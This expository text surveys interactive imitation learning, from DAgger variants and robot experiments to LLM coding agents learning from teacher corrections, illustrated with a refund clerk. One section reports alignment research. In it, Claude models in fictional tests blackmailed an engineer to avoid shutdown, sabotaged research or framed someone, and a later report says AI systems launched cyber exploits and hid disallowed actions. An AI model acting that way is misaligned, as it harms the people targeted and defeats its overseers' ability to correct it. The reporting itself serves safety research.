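Labelling every state takes a lot of work. Fifty claims of 100 steps each need 5,000 labels, or about 14 hours at ten seconds per label. People also label badly in some tasks. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this happens in driving. A driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds, and she loses that feedback when the imitator drives and her steering only produces labels.

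Sharing control does not solve this. When the program switches at random between the driver's actions and the imitator's, the car seems to respond late, and people change how they steer to compensate. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilots who notice that they have lost some control of an aircraft, correct too hard and make it swing back and forth. Even if the driver and the imitator would each keep the car stable alone, some patterns of switching can make it unstable. Her labels then record how she handles a car that follows only some of her actions, which is not what the imitator should learn.

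The clerk's work is slower, and she can think before she answers, but she may have to say what to write at step 40 of a conversation she would never have had. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that people find it hard to judge the right action in unfamiliar states without trying things out.

### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the imitator and takes full control when she thinks it has entered a dangerous state. She steers it back to safety, then returns control. Only her actions during these recoveries go into the training data. She therefore acts with normal feedback, in states the imitator led her into.

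Kelly and colleagues tested this with a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All the imitators started from the same 10,000 recorded actions by a human driver. In each of five rounds, DAgger and HG-DAgger then added as many as 2,000 labels, and behaviour cloning added the same amount of ordinary driving. In simulation, the DAgger imitator became unstable in the later rounds, when it controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had made the driver's labels worse.

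Kelly and colleagues also tested the imitators in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned imitator collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger imitator collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger imitator did neither. The HG-DAgger imitator's steering was also 21 per cent closer to the human driver's than the DAgger imitator's, by a statistical measure of distance. These results come from five obstacle courses, and they say the data are too few to establish much.

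The method depends on a person who watches constantly and reacts quickly, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where people cannot recognise danger in time. A clerk watching a claim could probably stop a report to the fraud team if the imitator paused before sending it, but she couldn't stop a reply that goes out within a second.

### Letting the imitator ask

Someone who supervises several agents cannot watch each of them continuously, so other methods let a program decide when to call her. SafeDAgger, from 2017, trains a second model to predict when the imitator's action would be far from the demonstrator's, and calls the supervisor when it would be. Its successor LazyDAgger uses a high threshold for calling her and a lower one for returning control to the agent, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth, as it could with a single threshold when the prediction is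 near it.

Hoque and colleagues argue that a difference between actions is a poor sign of danger. A robot arm in open space can safely take a different path from the demonstrator's, while a small difference can ruin a grasp. Their method, ThriftyDAgger, calls the person in two circumstances:

- The state is *novel*. Several networks trained on different samples of the data propose very different actions.
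- The state is *risky*. Another network estimates that the robot is unlikely to complete the task from there, even if it has seen many similar states.

The supervisor chooses how often she is willing to be called, for example on 1 per cent of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed it. She keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to hers and the estimated risk is below its median.

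In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. A person provided 30 demonstrations, then corrected the robot during 10,000 further steps. Behaviour cloning received extra demonstrations instead of corrections, with about as many actions as the person supplied under the other methods.

| Method | Who or what decides | Takeovers per episode in training | Human actions per episode in training | Success alone | Success with help |
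|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No takeovers | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference in action | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | The same, with two thresholds | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | The person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The takeover and action counts cover successful episodes only. SafeDAgger interrupted the person most often, yet the imitator it trained did no better alone than the cloned one. ThriftyDAgger interrupted them least but kept them working longest. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the average takeover length and L, the time lost in switching. By the table's numbers, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if L is more than about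 8 time steps, and less of a burden than HG-DAgger if L is more than about 38.

Removing either the novelty test or the risk test from ThriftyDAgger lowered its imitator's success rate without human help to 49 in 100. When a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, the imitator trained by behavior cloning failed all 15 attempts. Working alone, HG-DAgger's imitator succeeded 10 times and ThriftyDAgger's 12. Both succeeded every time when a person was available to help.

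Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, where a program decides when to call the supervisor, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the supervisors stepped in 7.9 times. With HG-DAgger, where the supervisors had to watch all three robots, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the supervisors stepped in 10.6 times. People seem to be worse than a fairly simple program at noticing which of several robots needs them. When a program called them, the supervisors played a card-matching game between calls, and found 33 pairs with ThriftyDAgger, 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger.

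A more recent rule, *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), checks the imitator's state instead of its actions. It calculates in advance which states the demonstrator is likely to be in at each moment of the task, and calls her only when the imitator strays from them. The imitator may act differently from her as long as it stays within those states, so the rule checks something closer to outcome than to action. In simulations with trained policies as demonstrators, it needed fewer changes of control than LazyDAgger. However, the program must know how far into the task the agent is, which is hard to judge for refund claims because each may take a different course.

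Long takeovers also have a drawback, which Wang and Kantor (2026) describe in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*. The longer a person stays in control, the further she moves from the states that the imitator reaches by itself. Constant switching keeps the data close to those states but gives poor labels. Wang and Kantor let the person work undisturbed, which gives good labels, and add variety afterwards. They estimate the imitator's typical errors from the spread of its predictions, shift the recorded states by errors of that size, and generate actions that lead back to the person's path. In simulation, this worked as well as the best of several hand-picked error sizes. Their demonstrator was a planning program, so it is not yet known how well the method works with people.

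### Language agents that learn from another model's corrections

Two recent studies apply DAgger's idea to language models that fix software bugs. In both, the teacher is an AI model, not a human. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. An attempt can take dozens of turns in which the agent searches files, runs commands and edits code.

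In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student model begin each task, then switch to the teacher model at a random turn between 0 and 30. The teacher receives the history in its own format, isn't told that another model wrote it, and works until the task ends. The researchers discard attempts whose fix fails the tests and train the student only on the teacher's turns in the rest.

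The 7-billion-parameter student learned from an open 32-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter student learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Compared with training on the teacher's complete demonstrations, the corrections raised the number of solved tasks by 14 per cent for the smaller student and 13 per cent for the larger. Mixtures of corrections and complete demonstrations did better than either alone. The larger student solved 39.0 per cent of tasks after training on 961 corrections and 961 complete demonstrations, 23 more tasks than after training on 2,000 complete demonstrations. Adding another 1,039 demonstrations raised its score to 40.0 per cent.

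Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far the students strayed from the teacher. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the students' histories with the teacher's. The distance grew sharply after about turn 10 and more slowly after turn 30, even though the students had already trained on the teacher's demonstrations. Corrections that began after turn 6 helped slightly more than those that began earlier, as one would expect if corrections supply examples of the states the student gets into.

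The choice of training data mattered as much as the corrections. When the larger student also trained on its own turns from the successful attempts, it scored 31.8 per cent instead of 40.0, barely above the 31.2 per cent it had started with. Leaving in attempts with long repetitive stretches, such as reading files 20 times in a row, lowered the score from 40.0 to 36.4 per cent. These attempts had passed the tests, so passing did not guarantee that the behaviour was worth copying.

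*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act, and the teacher's probability of being picked falls towards zero over the course of training. The teacher, a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion parameters, also outputs the action it would take at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on those outputs.

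Li and colleagues compared these mixed attempts with three other methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* uses the teacher's own successful attempts. In *on-policy distillation*, the student acts throughout and the teacher gives the probability that it would have written each of the student's tokens. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses only the test results. They also tried a variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, as in the study by Lauffer and colleagues. The scores cover the 466 tasks that ran on their system:

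| Training method | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The low GRPO scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO used only 293 training tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338. The lead over on-policy distillation is 18 tasks for the smaller student and 17 for the larger, so chance may explain part of it, though both students showed a lead. Other measurements support the covariate-shift explanation. Under supervised fine-tuning, the smaller student's divergence from the teacher, measured on the student's own attempts, first fell, then rose from 0.10 to about 0.126 as training continued.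 It stayed near 0.10 when the student was trained on mixed attempts.

These studies are good evidence that correcting the student in states it reaches itself helps more than adding demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence about human correctors. A model can label every turn of thousands of attempts without needing to feel in control of the computer. A person who takes over at turn 25 first has to read what the student did before then. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that their method could use human experts, but they did not test this.

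### Why does interaction help at all?

In theory, interaction should often make no difference. Foster and colleagues proved that when the imitator can represent a deterministic demonstrator exactly, log-loss cloning has a bound on the order of T ln N / n, for N candidate policies and n trajectories. The matching bound for DAgger is uT ln N / n, which is the same when u is 1 and worse when u is larger. They also proved that no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions, even in easy tasks.

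The bound for cloning does not cover continuous actions, which partly explains the gains from correction for karts and robot arms. Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so their gains need another explanation. Foster and colleagues suggest that interaction may help an imitator explore or make the demonstrator's policy easier to represent.

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on whether the imitator can represent the demonstrator. They first tested cases where it should be able to, by training a model with reinforcement learning and using the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. In a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers brought the copy up to the teacher's level, and on-policy distillation was neither more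 accurate nor faster. When the training answers came from a source the student could not match, such as a far larger model, supervised fine-tuning left the student well short of that source.

They then prove that recordings can be uninformative in this second situation even when a task has only one step, so errors cannot compound. Suppose the courier's tracking page is down. In 99 cases out of 100 the clerk telephones the depot, which the imitator cannot do. When the line is busy, she asks the customer for the driver's card or a photograph of the doorstep, depending on which one that courier accepts. The imitator could do the job perfectly by asking for the right one, but only one recording in 100 shows which it is. After 100 recordings for a courier, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none shows which one the courier accepts.

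In general, let R be the largest ratio between how often the best possible imitator takes an action and how often the demonstrator does, here 100. For any method that learns from n recordings alone, there are tasks on which the imitator falls short of the best possible reward by at least a constant times

R ln N / n

up to the point where the shortfall is total. If the imitator can represent a perfect demonstrator, it can simply copy her, so R is 1.

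In the interactive version, the imitator proposes an action and the teacher reveals how likely it would have been to take that action. When the imitator proposes the driver's card, the teacher answers 1 per cent if that courier accepts the card and zero if it doesn't, so one question per courier is enough.

This question differs from the one in DAgger, which is what the clerk would do herself. She would answer "telephone the depot" 99 times in 100, and the imitator would learn nothing new. In a one-step task, the imitator's actions do not affect which states come up, so DAgger's labels only add more recordings, and the lower bound still applies. The theorem therefore explains why on-policy distillation can beat supervised fine-tuning, but not why turn-by-turn mixing with DAgger's labels beat both in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

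Non-realisability probably matters there too, for the older reason. If the student can represent its teacher, ε falls towards zero with enough data, so it hardly matters whether T or T² multiplies it. If it can't, some error remains, and the training data determine where. Training on recordings reduces error mainly in the states the teacher visits, while DAgger reduces it mainly in the states the student reaches.

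Asking about the imitator's own proposals helps only if the teacher's answers point towards good work. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for an answer, such as the logarithm of its probability, into three parts:

score = αr + h + b

where r is the true quality of the answer from 0 to 1, α is how strongly the score follows quality, b depends only on the question, and h is everything else that the teacher prefers, such as brevity. Now take all the policies open to the student whose average score is within η of the best. If none of them gains more than δ from h compared with the student's best policy, then each of them falls short of that policy in true quality by at most

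(η + δ) / α

So the teacher's preferences must either follow quality closely or depart from it only in ways that the student cannot copy.

A toy example shows how much a student's accuracy can depend on whether it has to trade quality for resemblance to its teacher. The teacher picks points on a map, scattered around a spot two units west and two units north of the centre, and any point in the northern half is correct. Neither of the two students can copy the teacher. One can move its aim only north and south, so it settles two units north of the centre and is right 97.7 per cent of the time. The other can move its aim only along the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Moving north-east brings it closer to the teacher's latitude but further from the teacher's longitude, so it stays at the centre and is right half the time.

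The choice of teacher also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model by on-policy distillation from two 7-billion-parameter teachers. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent with one teacher, but only to 27.1 per cent with the other. The teacher that produced the larger gain also had the smaller estimated value of the bound. A separate guarantee, for training on limited data, holds only if the student already produces good answers some of the time, because otherwise the teacher has none to favour.

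A student trained this way may get results close to its teacher's without acting much like it. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from it. Answer lengths alone showed that the two models' answer distributions were at least 30 per cent apart, yet their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

A person is harder to represent than another language model, so interaction should matter at least as much when the demonstrator is human. But the clerk cannot give the probability that she would have asked for the driver's card, and if she always telephones, that probability is zero for both the right request and the wrong one. She can say which request would do the job, but she is then judging by the purpose of the work rather than reporting what she would have done.

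## Copying what people do and what they mean to do

The refund clerk approves claims under £20 without asking for a photograph. She may do this because checking a small claim takes more time than the claim is worth, because customers seldom lie about small sums, or because the shop wants to seem generous. The recordings look the same in each case. The imitator's time costs almost nothing, so if she was saving time, the imitator should ask for photographs. If the shop wanted to seem generous, the imitator should keep approving small claims without them.

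Her actions can also differ from what she intends. She sometimes clicks "refuse" when she means "approve", and late in a shift she refuses claims with long attachments out of habit. Behaviour cloning copies the slips and the habit, and it applies the £20 rule even in circumstances that the rule may not suit.

Suppose the shop starts selling download codes after the clerk has left, and a customer claims £15 for a code that doesn't work. No clerk ever settled such a claim, so the imitator has no action to copy. Its network still gives a probability to every action, and it may well approve the claim because the sum is small. A photograph can't show whether the code is faulty, since a used code looks the same. The shop could check whether anyone has redeemed the code, but the old clerk never had to do that with parcels. A new clerk who knew the reason for the £20 rule could work out whether the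 check was worth making. To be faithful here, the imitator has to serve the old clerk's purpose, which her recorded actions may not reveal.

### Demonstrators who slip

Random slips are the easiest gap between intention and behaviour to analyse. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe a demonstrator who follows her intended policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws her action from some other distribution:

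recorded policy = (1 − η) × intended policy + η × slips

The imitator has to match the intended policy, but its training data come only from the recorded one. If η is 0.05, the clerk makes about five slips in a 100-step claim and completes only 0.6 per cent of such claims without a slip. A perfect copy of her recorded behaviour would slip just as often.

Engineers who know η and the distribution of slips can correct for them. They look for the policy that best predicts the recordings once the same slips have been added to it. Sriraman and colleagues prove that this works with enough data, but the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of about

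(1 − η)^−(T + 2)

For η = 0.05, this is 187 over 100 steps and about 32,000 over 200. For η = 0.001, it is 1.1 over 100 steps, so the problem becomes serious when slips are common enough to occur in most trajectories. On some tasks, every method that learns from recordings alone needs exponentially many recordings. The lower bound has an extra factor of η, so for η = 0.05 it is about 9 over 100 steps and 1,500 over 200, ignoring constants.

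The number grows so fast because a slip can take a case off its intended course permanently. In the worst case, where every slip does so, only about 60 of 10,000 recordings still follow the intended course at step 100. The others show what the clerk does after a mistake. If she usually gets back on course within a step or two, the recordings show far more of what she intended.

Asking the clerk about states the imitator has reached, as DAgger does, removes the exponential growth. A slip in her answer spoils only that label, because the case continues from the imitator's action. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed then grows at most in proportion to T². If she intends a single action in each state, the penalty for her slips is a factor of about (1 + η)/(1 − η)², or 1.16 for η = 0.05, however long the task is.

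Engineers rarely know how often a person slips. If the clerk approves 60 per cent of similar claims and refuses the rest, she may mean to approve them all, or she may mean to vary her choice. To settle this, Sriraman and colleagues assume that she intends one action in each state and that no single wrong action has a probability above ρ when she slips. The intended action then has a probability of at least 1 − η, and any other action has at most ηρ. The intended action is therefore the most common one if

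η(1 + ρ) < 1

Under this condition, a version of their algorithm finds the intended policy without knowing η, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on T.

The clerk's habit violates the condition. When she is tired, she refuses nearly every claim with a long attachment, so η and ρ are both close to 1 in those states. Her refusals then look like what she intends. More answers from the same hour would only reinforce that impression, though she might give better answers the next morning.

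Sriraman and colleagues tested their approach on a small transformer that learns to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7), writing down the running total at each step. The teacher was a network that did this perfectly. They made a noisy version of it by replacing each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and making every later total random once one was wrong. Only about one in 340 of the noisy recordings has every total right.

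With the perfect teacher, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, cloning learned nothing from more than a million examples. Standard on-policy distillation, where the student writes and the teacher responds to each token, also learned nothing. The two new methods reached perfect accuracy. Their main difference from standard distillation is that the student always writes its most probable token during practice instead of drawing one at random. A random draw can produce a wrong total, after which this teacher's answers are useless. Interaction therefore helps only in states where a teacher can still give useful answers.

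The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. The researchers added noise by raising the teacher's *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. The teacher solved 60 per cent of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. Only one of the five methods still taught the student anything useful at temperature 4. That method uses the teacher's exact probability for each token the student proposes, which a person could not supply. The other new method needs only the teacher's answers, and it worked on the earlier arithmetic test but not on GSM-8K.

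### Inferring what the demonstrator wants

Inverse reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the score that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing, but many different scores can fit the same behaviour. A score of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is better than another. Less trivially, a score that rewards saving the clerk's time and one that rewards generosity can both make approving a £15 claim without a photograph the best choice.

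Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, use a form of the method that never has to settle on one score. Let J(π, r) be the average total that policy π earns under score r, and let π_D be the demonstrator's policy. The imitator looks for the policy π that makes this gap as small as possible:

max over r of [J(π_D, r) − J(π, r)]

Training alternates between two stages. A program finds a candidate score on which the demonstrator leads the imitator by a wide margin, and the imitator then practises to close the gap. For a self-driving car, the candidates might include scores for staying in the centre of the lane and for obeying speed limits. If the true score is among the candidates and no gap remains on any of them, the imitator does at least as well as the demonstrator by the true score.

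If the list of candidates contains every possible way of scoring states and actions, the imitator can close every gap only by reaching each state and taking each action as often as the demonstrator did, which is copying again. A shorter list gives the imitator more freedom to act differently, but it may leave out the true purpose. The comparison also cannot settle what to do about download codes, because two candidates that agree on every parcel claim may disagree about codes, and the clerk never handled a code that could show which is right.

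The imitator may also be unable to pursue the purpose the way the demonstrator did. Engineers often start the agent in states taken from demonstrations to save practice time. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from halfway but unable to get halfway. They prove that practice is more useful when the starting states also cover those the agent's own best policy would reach. The refund imitator cannot telephone, so it would gain little from practising claims that begin just after a call to the depot.

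### Learning the value of actions

An imitator can also learn how good each action is without inferring a separate score for every outcome. The demonstrator's *value function*, Q(s, a), is the expected total score if someone takes action a in state s and the demonstrator acts from then on. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this function can be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy. Suppose the clerk can settle each of 20 kinds of claim equally well by email or by chat. She then has 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible policies, all with the same value function. An imitator that only has to match her results doesn't need to know which policy she follows.

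Their method, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), starts with a list of candidate value functions and never sees the score. It learns one step of the task at a time:

1. Let the imitator act up to step t in many trajectories, using what it has learned for the earlier steps. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each state it reaches.
2. Begin with a policy for step t that gives every action the same probability.
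3. Find the candidate value function by which her answers beat the imitator's choices by the most.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(λQ(s, a)), where Q is that function and λ sets the size of the change, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to step t + 1.

The method works because regret is a sum over steps. Each step adds the average value of the demonstrator's choice minus the value of the imitator's, in the states that the imitator reaches. If the imitator's choices compare well with the demonstrator's under the worst candidate value function, they also compare well under the true one, as long as it is among the candidates. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, no matter how complicated the demonstrator's policy is. But the bound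 also grows with T⁵, so it is of little use for a 100-step claim.

Viano and colleagues prove that recordings alone cannot give the same benefit. Suppose the clerk always settles claims by email, although she could settle them just as well by chat. An imitator guided only by these values uses chat half the time. The chat window has two buttons, one that pays the customer and one that cancels the claim, and the recordings never show which is which. The imitator therefore gets a quarter of its claims wrong however many recordings it has, though asking the clerk one question would fix this.

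Copying her preference for email would also avoid the problem, but the imitator would then have to learn her preference for every kind of claim, which using values was supposed to make unnecessary. In general, the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to the number of states, even in tasks with only two steps and two candidate value functions.

Knowing the exact score would not be enough either. Viano and colleagues prove that an imitator may still need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, even if it knows the score for every state and action and can question the demonstrator. It can tell from the score which situations are good, but not which actions lead to them. Similarly, a clerk who knows that the shop wants lost parcels traced still has to learn which form starts a trace.

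In experiments on four standard control tasks, the demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the imitators had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Each method learned from ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions, and the researchers repeated every test 50 times. When the imitator was as large as the demonstrator, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but they got worse as the imitator shrank. OVI performed best at every size and still did well with two units per layer. A value-based method that used only recordings usually deteriorated faster than OVI. These experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, so they do not test the exact algorithm in the proof.

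In another task, an artificial one with many equally good policies, OVI matched the demonstrator's score much sooner than DAgger. DAgger's trajectories gradually came to resemble the demonstrator's, while OVI's remained as different as before. OVI is therefore faithful to the demonstrator's score, but it is faithful to the demonstrator's actions only where the score requires it. If the clerk was patient with confused customers and none of the candidate value functions reflects patience, nothing in OVI would preserve that patience.

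### Training on reasons as well as actions

People can state their purposes so that the imitator doesn't have to infer them. If the clerk had written "not worth the time to check" beside each small approval, the recordings would show that the clerk was saving time, not being generous. An imitator can learn to write such notes by ordinary behaviour cloning, with the explanation treated as part of the action.

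Anthropic has tried something similar with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the models from misbehaving in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 AI-written transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant again refused to misbehave in every transcript, but it explained why more often. The best version of this training lowered the rate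 to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Training on a different kind of situation worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the data. In these transcripts, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve behaviour in audits that differed from them.

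Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failures to a gap in what the models had learned to imitate. Earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the assistant had no tools. They think that when a model could act, it reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

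This is good evidence that the content of a demonstration matters beyond the choice it records, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference. The most successful extra instructions also told the assistant to be open, follow rules and leave final decisions to people, so the transcripts may have differed in several ways. Better explanations also don't show that a model acts for the reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

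Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can do this, the less we can learn from its written reasons about how it decides.

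Training against specific faults can carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks for these faults already existed, so the agents could measure their progress. The shop can't write such a test for download codes until someone decides how it should settle those claims.

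## An imitator that asks for help when unsure

Interactive correction can teach the refund imitator not to report honest customers for fraud, but only after it has reported one. In a game, an agent can start again after a mistake, but a wrongly reported customer may leave the shop for good.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues don't assume that the environment ever resets. Their imitator acts in a single unending task and starts with no recordings of the demonstrator. When it is unsure what she would do, it lets her choose the action, before it has made a mistake. ThriftyDAgger also asks a person for help when its networks predict different actions, but Cohen and colleagues prove limits on what can go wrong under their rule.

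### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each is a complete policy with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose herself.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
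3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Draw an action with these probabilities, which usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, written θ, ask the demonstrator to take the step.

Suppose three models of the clerk have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The imitator ignores the lightest model because it holds 0.05 of the combined weight, which is less than α. For the claim on the screen, the heaviest model assigns a probability of 0.9 to approval and 0.1 to a request for a photograph. The second model assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves with probability 0.6, asks for a photograph with probability 0.1, and calls the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.3.

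The imitator asks the clerk for help because its models disagree about what she would do, not because her choices vary. If every model it kept assigned a probability of 0.5 to each of two actions, the imitator would choose between them at random and never ask her.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulation of the travel agent who recommends restaurants. She has three clients, and for each recommendation she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features: many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her, and the imitator starts with all of them.

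The simulation lasts 32,768 steps. A client needs a recommendation at about three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run over 20 runs, or for 4 per cent of the recommendations. No client left in any run.

Setting α to 10⁻¹⁴ makes the imitator very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the correct model assigned a probability of 2/9 to a certain combination of features for one client. The imitator assigned it only 1/9, because at that α it still included a rival model whose weight had fallen to about one in four million.

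### What Cohen and colleagues prove

Their results concern the true model, meaning the one on the list that matches the demonstrator exactly. Let w be its prior weight. The chance that the imitator keeps it at every step, for ever, is at least

1 − α/w

This follows from a general fact about Bayes' rule. When a model is true, the chance that its weight ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is at most x. The imitator can drop the true model only if that model's weight falls from its starting value w to below α, which has a chance of at most α/w. If all models of the travel agent start with equal weight, α/w is about five in a billion.

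The next result limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The left side sums cubes over infinitely many steps, so the total can be finite only if the questions become rare, though they need not stop. For example, if θₜ = 1/√t, the cubes have a finite sum, but the imitator still asks roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keeps asking forever.

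For the travel agency, the right side of the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The true total cannot exceed 32,768, the number of steps, so the theorem would start to limit the number of questions only after some 10⁵⁰ steps. The 487 questions are therefore an experimental result that the theory does not explain. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better one is possible.

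The result they consider strongest concerns unlikely events. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because it uses the lowest probability on offer. The demonstrator's own choices, when the imitator asks her, add at most θ times her usual probability. So each action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely as before. In the example with three models, if the heaviest is true, the chance of a photograph request rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. Over a whole trajectory,

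P(trajectory with imitator) ≤ P(trajectory with demonstrator) × (1 + θ₀)(1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…

If the values of θ add up to 2, no trajectory becomes more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

From this, Cohen and colleagues derive a bound on the probability, under the imitator, of any event over t steps. The bound falls towards zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but very slowly. In the travel agency, the bound is below 1 only for events that the agent would cause with a probability under e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), a decimal point followed by about 27 billion billion zeros.

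The guarantee is much more useful for actions the demonstrator would *never* take. If she gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator for as long as it keeps the true model. The chance that the imitator ever takes such an action is therefore at most α/w. If a client insists on a Michelin star, the chance that the imitator ever picks somewhere without one is at most about five in a billion.

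### Why rare events matter more than average error

Suppose the clerk would send one customer's bank details to another customer once in a billion claims, and her imitator would do so once in a hundred claims. At 100 steps per claim, this adds one error per 10,000 steps, which would hardly change the result of a test of average accuracy. The bounds for behaviour cloning and DAgger also assume a maximum loss per step, so this error cannot be treated as much worse than any other.

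Cohen and colleagues argue that a cap of this kind is wrong for rare events. People put up with many bad things that happen one time in ten, but they work hard to keep devastating ones rare. A rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent should therefore worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. A demonstrator who never does something may have an arbitrarily good reason, and the imitator can avoid doing it without knowing that reason.

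### What the guarantees assume

The list of models must contain the demonstrator's exact policy. In theory it could contain every program that runs in linear time, with the prior weight halving for each extra bit of length. But even if a program of only 1,000 bits could describe the clerk, w would be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on the number of questions would be above 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. Letting her act alone for a while first would help, because whenever half of the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, her next action roughly doubles the weight of the true model.

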